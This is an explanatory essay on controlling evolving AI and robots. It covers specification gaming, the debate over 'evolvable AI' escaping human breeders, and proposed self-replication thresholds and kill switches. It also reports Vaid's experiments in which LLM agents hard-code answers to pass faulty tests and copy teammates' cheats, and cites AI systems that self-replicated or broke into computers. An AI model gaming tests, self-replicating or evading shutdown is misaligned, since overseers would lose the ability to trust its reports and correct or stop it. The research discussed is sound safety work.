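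*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.2 to write code for mazes, obstacle courses and driving scenes, and to write programs that solve them. The system keeps every past program and chooses among them at random, with probabilities set to make the lowest success rate across environments as high as possible. For example, if program A solves an open maze 90% of the time and a maze with locked doors 10% of the time, and program B solves them 30% and 70% of the time, then choosing A a third of the time and B two-thirds gives a 50% success rate in both mazes. The worst-case rate is 10% for A alone and 30% for B alone.

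The model then writes an environment that the mixture handles badly, and a new program to solve it. Rewarding difficulty can produce impossible environments, so Sygkounas and colleagues added handwritten checks that each maze could be solved. They found that the mixture was essential to keep the agent from forgetting how to solve earlier environments. But the agent picks its program before seeing the maze. If it could recognise the maze first, it would succeed 90% or 70% of the time instead of 50%.

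## What experimenters can steer and what escapes them

Sygkounas and colleagues steered their search with handwritten checks on the mazes. Other experimenters intervened elsewhere, and the table gives one example of each means of control.

| What they changed | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Waibel and colleagues paid the whole group for a large token, instead of only the two robots that pushed it | Unrelated robots switched to small tokens, and their average score fell |
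| Opponents | Nolfi and Floreano drew opponents from all past generations, instead of only the last ten | Robots kept each strategy for longer, so selection could refine it |
| Fixed surroundings | Baker and colleagues removed the random walls from hide-and-seek | Agents went through at most four stages of strategy instead of six |
| Body and sensors | Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera | Both sides' tournament scores rose over the generations |
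| Grouping | Floreano and colleagues grouped clones together instead of unrelated robots | Lights helped the robots to find food instead of hindering them |
| Right to reproduce | Haasdijk let robots that collected more poisonous pucks pass on their genomes more often | Robots kept collecting pucks that shortened their lives |

Grouping gave the most predictable results, since Waibel and colleagues could predict from relatedness, costs and benefits whether altruism would spread. The score was harder to use. In the token experiment, a large token was worth ten points in total both before and after the change, but the new distribution of those points was enough on its own to turn the robots away from the tokens that earned the group most.

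In hide-and-seek, a hard limit constrained behavior more reliably than a penalty. Hiders that lost points for going near the outer wall took twice as long to learn to trap the seekers, but they still learned to do it. Seekers never unlocked a ramp that the hiders had locked, because the simulator did not allow it. Such a limit still depends on the software working correctly, and some hiders used a flaw in the simulated physics to remove ramps from the arena.

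None of these changes determined the behaviour in detail. For example, grouping clones made the lights useful but did not determine whether they marked the food or the poison.

### Goals, rewards and habits

A distinction from Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, helps to locate where control fails. They separate three things that are easy to confuse:

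- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter has in mind, including the unspoken wish that nobody gets hurt.
- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn for themselves.

A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which would satisfy the explicit incentive but not the ideal objective. Humans illustrate the other gap, between the incentive and the goals an agent pursues. Biological evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, but people pursue stand-ins such as food and sex. These once served reproduction well, but no longer reliably do now that people have birth control and plentiful food.

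Both gaps appear in the Lausanne experiments with lights. Suppose an engineer had set up the arena to get robots that guide each other to food. Unrelated robots selected as individuals had an explicit incentive to outscore the others at the food, and therefore to keep them away. This gap between objective and incentive explains why misleading lights evolved. The lights worked because the robots had evolved an attraction to blue light, and in most runs they kept this habit even after the light had stopped leading reliably to food, which is the gap between incentive and habit. The pattern is the same even though these robots could not learn during their lives and "agent incentives" describes their wiring only loosely.

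Ecoffet and colleagues expect such gaps to be wider in open-ended search, which aims at continual innovation instead of a fixed target. An engineer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy directly, but an experimenter who wants intelligence and rewards only survival and reproduction is guessing that intelligence will follow.

Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that some divergence may be desirable. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans pursue ends other than leaving as many offspring as possible. Agents that strictly followed their explicit incentives might never develop anything comparable. This is a fair description of human history, but it offers little comfort to a designer. The argument works only because they treat beneficial intelligence as evolution's goal, whereas a designer who wanted reproduction would count birth control as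 a failure.

Researchers also ask whether an open-ended search would produce similar results if run again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that replaying the history of life would probably not produce human-level intelligence again. Robot experimenters can rerun their histories, and have done so with mixed results. Wischmann and colleagues' populations all evolved a signal for food but did not all use the same code. The champions of *Digital Red Queen* became somewhat more alike in behaviour but not in how they were written. Experimenters can apparently predict the kind of behaviour more reliably than the form it will take.

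### Winning by crashing the opponents

Evolved programs sometimes win without outplaying their opponents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects dozens of surprising results, including one from a student competition in a course that Risto Miikkulainen taught. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One student evolved a neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances. The network evolved to play such a square straight away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

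The network won, which is what selection rewarded. Sims's creatures that toppled onto the cube used the simulated world of the contest, but this network exploited its opponents' computer memory, which nobody had thought of as part of the game.

Limiting the size of the board would have blocked this route, once someone had noticed it. Co-evolving opponents might also have blocked it, for instance by storing only the occupied squares, but new opponents have new weaknesses too. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes, so their examples show that evolution can find such routes but not how often it does.

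### Breeders and ecosystems

Although the network's opponents crashed, the student still decided which networks left offspring. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal *PNAS* on what might happen if people lost that power over AI. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. People set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

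Most of the robot experiments were breeder scenarios, although mEDEA, which let genomes spread without scoring them, came closer to an ecosystem. Tierra was an ecosystem inside a sealed computer. Müller and colleagues take its parasites and cheaters as evidence that selfish replication reliably produces parasitism and cheating, even in very simple systems. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they use the rabies virus to show that intelligence is not necessary either, since the virus manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself.

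They think breeding AI is risky too. Farmers select cattle for traits such as milk, which do not help the cattle escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and human control depends on the gap in ability between people and AI systems.

Their other main argument is that imperfect control selects for resistance, as antibiotics do. In a made-up example, a population contains 10,000 ordinary self-copying programs and ten copies of a rare variant. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the variants, which leaves 100 and five. If the survivors then multiply tenfold, there are 1,000 and 50, and a second clean-up leaves ten ordinary programs and 25 variants. The clean-ups have cut the total from about 10,000 to 35, but most of the survivors are now hard to remove. If the survivors keep multiplying tenfold between clean-ups, the variants increase fivefold with every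 further round.

Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they would also require human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself. Reviewers would check the origin of model adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) and merged models, because both pass traits on.

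The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is far off. He and Simon Friederich argued in 2025 that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it, according to the abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They compare AI development with domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience.

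The two sides disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites programs from an archive and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, partly because the programs also improve their own ability to write code. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks and that success on them largely determines which programs leave offspring; none of the programs reproduces outside the laboratory.

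Müller and colleagues object that control over AI is already spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select for virality or for evading filters, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that all these people are still breeders. Their different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs in many directions. Someone who breeds an AI for cyberattacks can do great harm, but the AI is then serving a human purpose.

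### What the robots add to the dispute

Boudry has the stronger argument about who does the selecting in 2026, but the robot experiments make his conclusion less reassuring than he suggests. Experimenters who had full control over the robots' reproduction still did not fully control their behaviour.

He cites chess programs, which decades of selection have made far stronger than any human and no harder to control. They can act only by choosing moves, so they have little chance to do anything but play. The five-in-a-row network had the same limit but still crashed its opponents. The network gained no lasting power from this, but the case shows that restricting a program's actions does not always make it safe.

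Deception is a better test, because Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives a clear condition for it. Biologists use the word for false information that benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gets no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. It may produce deceptive text, or declare its love to a user, because people wrote such text. If a model does deceive, its developers will train the next version not to.

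The Lausanne robots met Boudry's condition because those that spent more time at the food had more offspring, and keeping rivals away helped them. Misleading lights evolved even though the experimenters controlled every act of reproduction, so deception can evolve without an escape into the wild. But the experimenters could also prevent deception by grouping clones together, which supports Boudry's view that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who sets them.

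In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives a system leverage over people, which could help the system gain the ability to replicate. They also warn that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes this point but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without understanding genetics.

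Dogs are a poor guide to rare failures in neural networks. Gleave and colleagues' runner did well in ordinary matches, and only an opponent trained to beat it exposed its weakness. Breeders of AI can search for weaknesses in the same way, so judging an AI by its behaviour can still be useful, though it can never rule out every failure.

Boudry also doubts that escaped AI would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus programs have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He expects obedient AI to hunt down escaped AI. Tierra supports both sides, since hosts and ordinary parasites persisted together but hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. In Peterson and colleagues' simulation, populations of robots that controlled their own mating either died out or multiplied until the run stopped. Extinctions caused by parasites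 also seem rare in nature partly because a parasite that destroys its only host disappears too, leaving neither species to observe.

It is harder to settle how soon any of this could matter. Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but it would allow evolution to begin. Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, they invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation before the evidence is complete. Boudry replies that precaution has downsides too. For example, several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

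Both sides would still ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually get out, by accident or through malice.

### Measuring when a system can evolve

A ban needs a test for what counts as a self-replicating, evolving system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check for five properties:

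1. The system can copy itself or start new instances.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
3. Something varies them, such as rewriting, merging or further training.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or the ability to avoid removal.
5. The system has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser, cloud computers or a robot.

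By this test, *Digital Red Queen* is an evolving system that is strongly contained. Its warriors persist in an archive, a language model varies them, and battles select among them. But a warrior can copy itself only within the simulated memory of one battle, and it has no access to anything outside. Giving the same loop a cloud account would change two of the five answers without changing the language model, so a test of the model alone would not detect the difference.

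Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Their proposed limits include barring agents from deploying themselves without supervision or buying cloud computing on their own. They do not say how much of each property should trigger these controls.

### Controlling robots that can build robots

For physical robots, reproduction is easier to control because somebody has to build the offspring. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues planned for 3D printers and assembly arms to do this automatically, and expected the first such robots within about a decade. The reproducing robots that Peterson and colleagues described in 2026 still existed only in simulation.

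Eiben and colleagues worry that robots could multiply and use up space, energy or materials. They also worry that selection for a task could favour harmful shortcuts, such as dismantling houses for the stone. In the longer term, robots might come to run people's lives just by making better decisions. Neither of the first two dangers requires human-level intelligence, since insects can do great damage in large numbers.

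Their main proposal is to let robots reproduce only in a central facility. Its operators could limit how many robots they build per day, test each new robot before release, and use a "kill switch" to stop all reproduction. They could also check a genome for safety before building the robot and destroy the genome if it failed. This is the opposite of embodied evolution, although Watson and colleagues' robots could not multiply, since their genes could spread only to existing bodies.

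Peterson and colleagues' results give central control some support, since only a central ranking kept their population both stable and good at walking. But those robots had no way to evade the ranking, and evasion is the difficulty that Eiben and colleagues expect. They list several ways in which evolving robots might escape:

| Escape route | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Robots find a way to reproduce outside the facility | Control the supply of an ingredient they need |
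| Robots stop sharing data about what they do | Build a flight recorder into every robot |
| Values that designers installed disappear over the generations | Check for those values in every new robot |
| Robots evolve features that people find lovable, so nobody wants to switch them off | None proposed |

The Khepera predators lost the ability to avoid walls once it stopped affecting their fitness, which shows why the third check matters. A value that restrains a robot could disappear in the same way, and faster if the restraint lowered the robot's fitness. The fourth route requires no intention on the robot's part. If people tend to spare robots with big eyes, those robots will leave more offspring.

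Eiben and colleagues also propose simulations that forecast where evolution is heading. They admit that this is beyond reach for real-world robots, but point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Such forecasts of evolution may be limited, since both one-signal and two-signal populations arose under identical conditions.

Finally, someone has to answer for the results, even though the engineers who build an evolutionary system do not design the robots it produces several generations later. Eiben and colleagues want at least one person to understand the process and its moral significance well enough to take responsibility, and they acknowledge that nobody yet does. They add that if people come to regard evolving robots as a form of life, using the kill switch may itself seem wrong.

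### Cheating that spreads without reproduction

All these proposals assume that unwanted behaviour spreads through offspring, but it can also spread by imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, but allowed them to stop and report a problem. An agent cheated if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer.

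In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. The figures below come from separate experiments with the same model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
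| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: the label "accepted" acts as permission, and the teammate's code shows a method that works. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

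Nothing evolved in these experiments. Every agent ran on a model whose parameters stayed fixed, no agent reproduced, and an agent's success did not affect which agents came next. Robots in embodied evolution change their own controllers when they copy a neighbour's genome, whereas for these agents only the text they were given changed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70% compared with 32%), but only within the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

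Cheating nevertheless spread between agents. Vaid connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended on the task.

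Warnings helped if they came early. In one experiment, after an honest agent gave a warning, the cheating rate was 20% when the record had no labels, but 82% when it had already labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, with unlabelled records, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no warning was given. That number was 12 after one warning and two after a second.

The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one type of task, so they don't show how often such outbreaks start by themselves in ordinary work.

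Central control over reproduction would not have stopped this cheating, because no agent reproduced. Imitation could also turn into selection if developers trained new models on work that an automatic check had accepted, since cheats that passed would shape the next generation. Vaid calls it an open problem whether this would cause lasting harm. Vaid's suggested remedies apply to the shared record. A system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and honest agents should be able to warn others before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help by keeping agents from seeing and copying them, but nobody has tested this in these networks.
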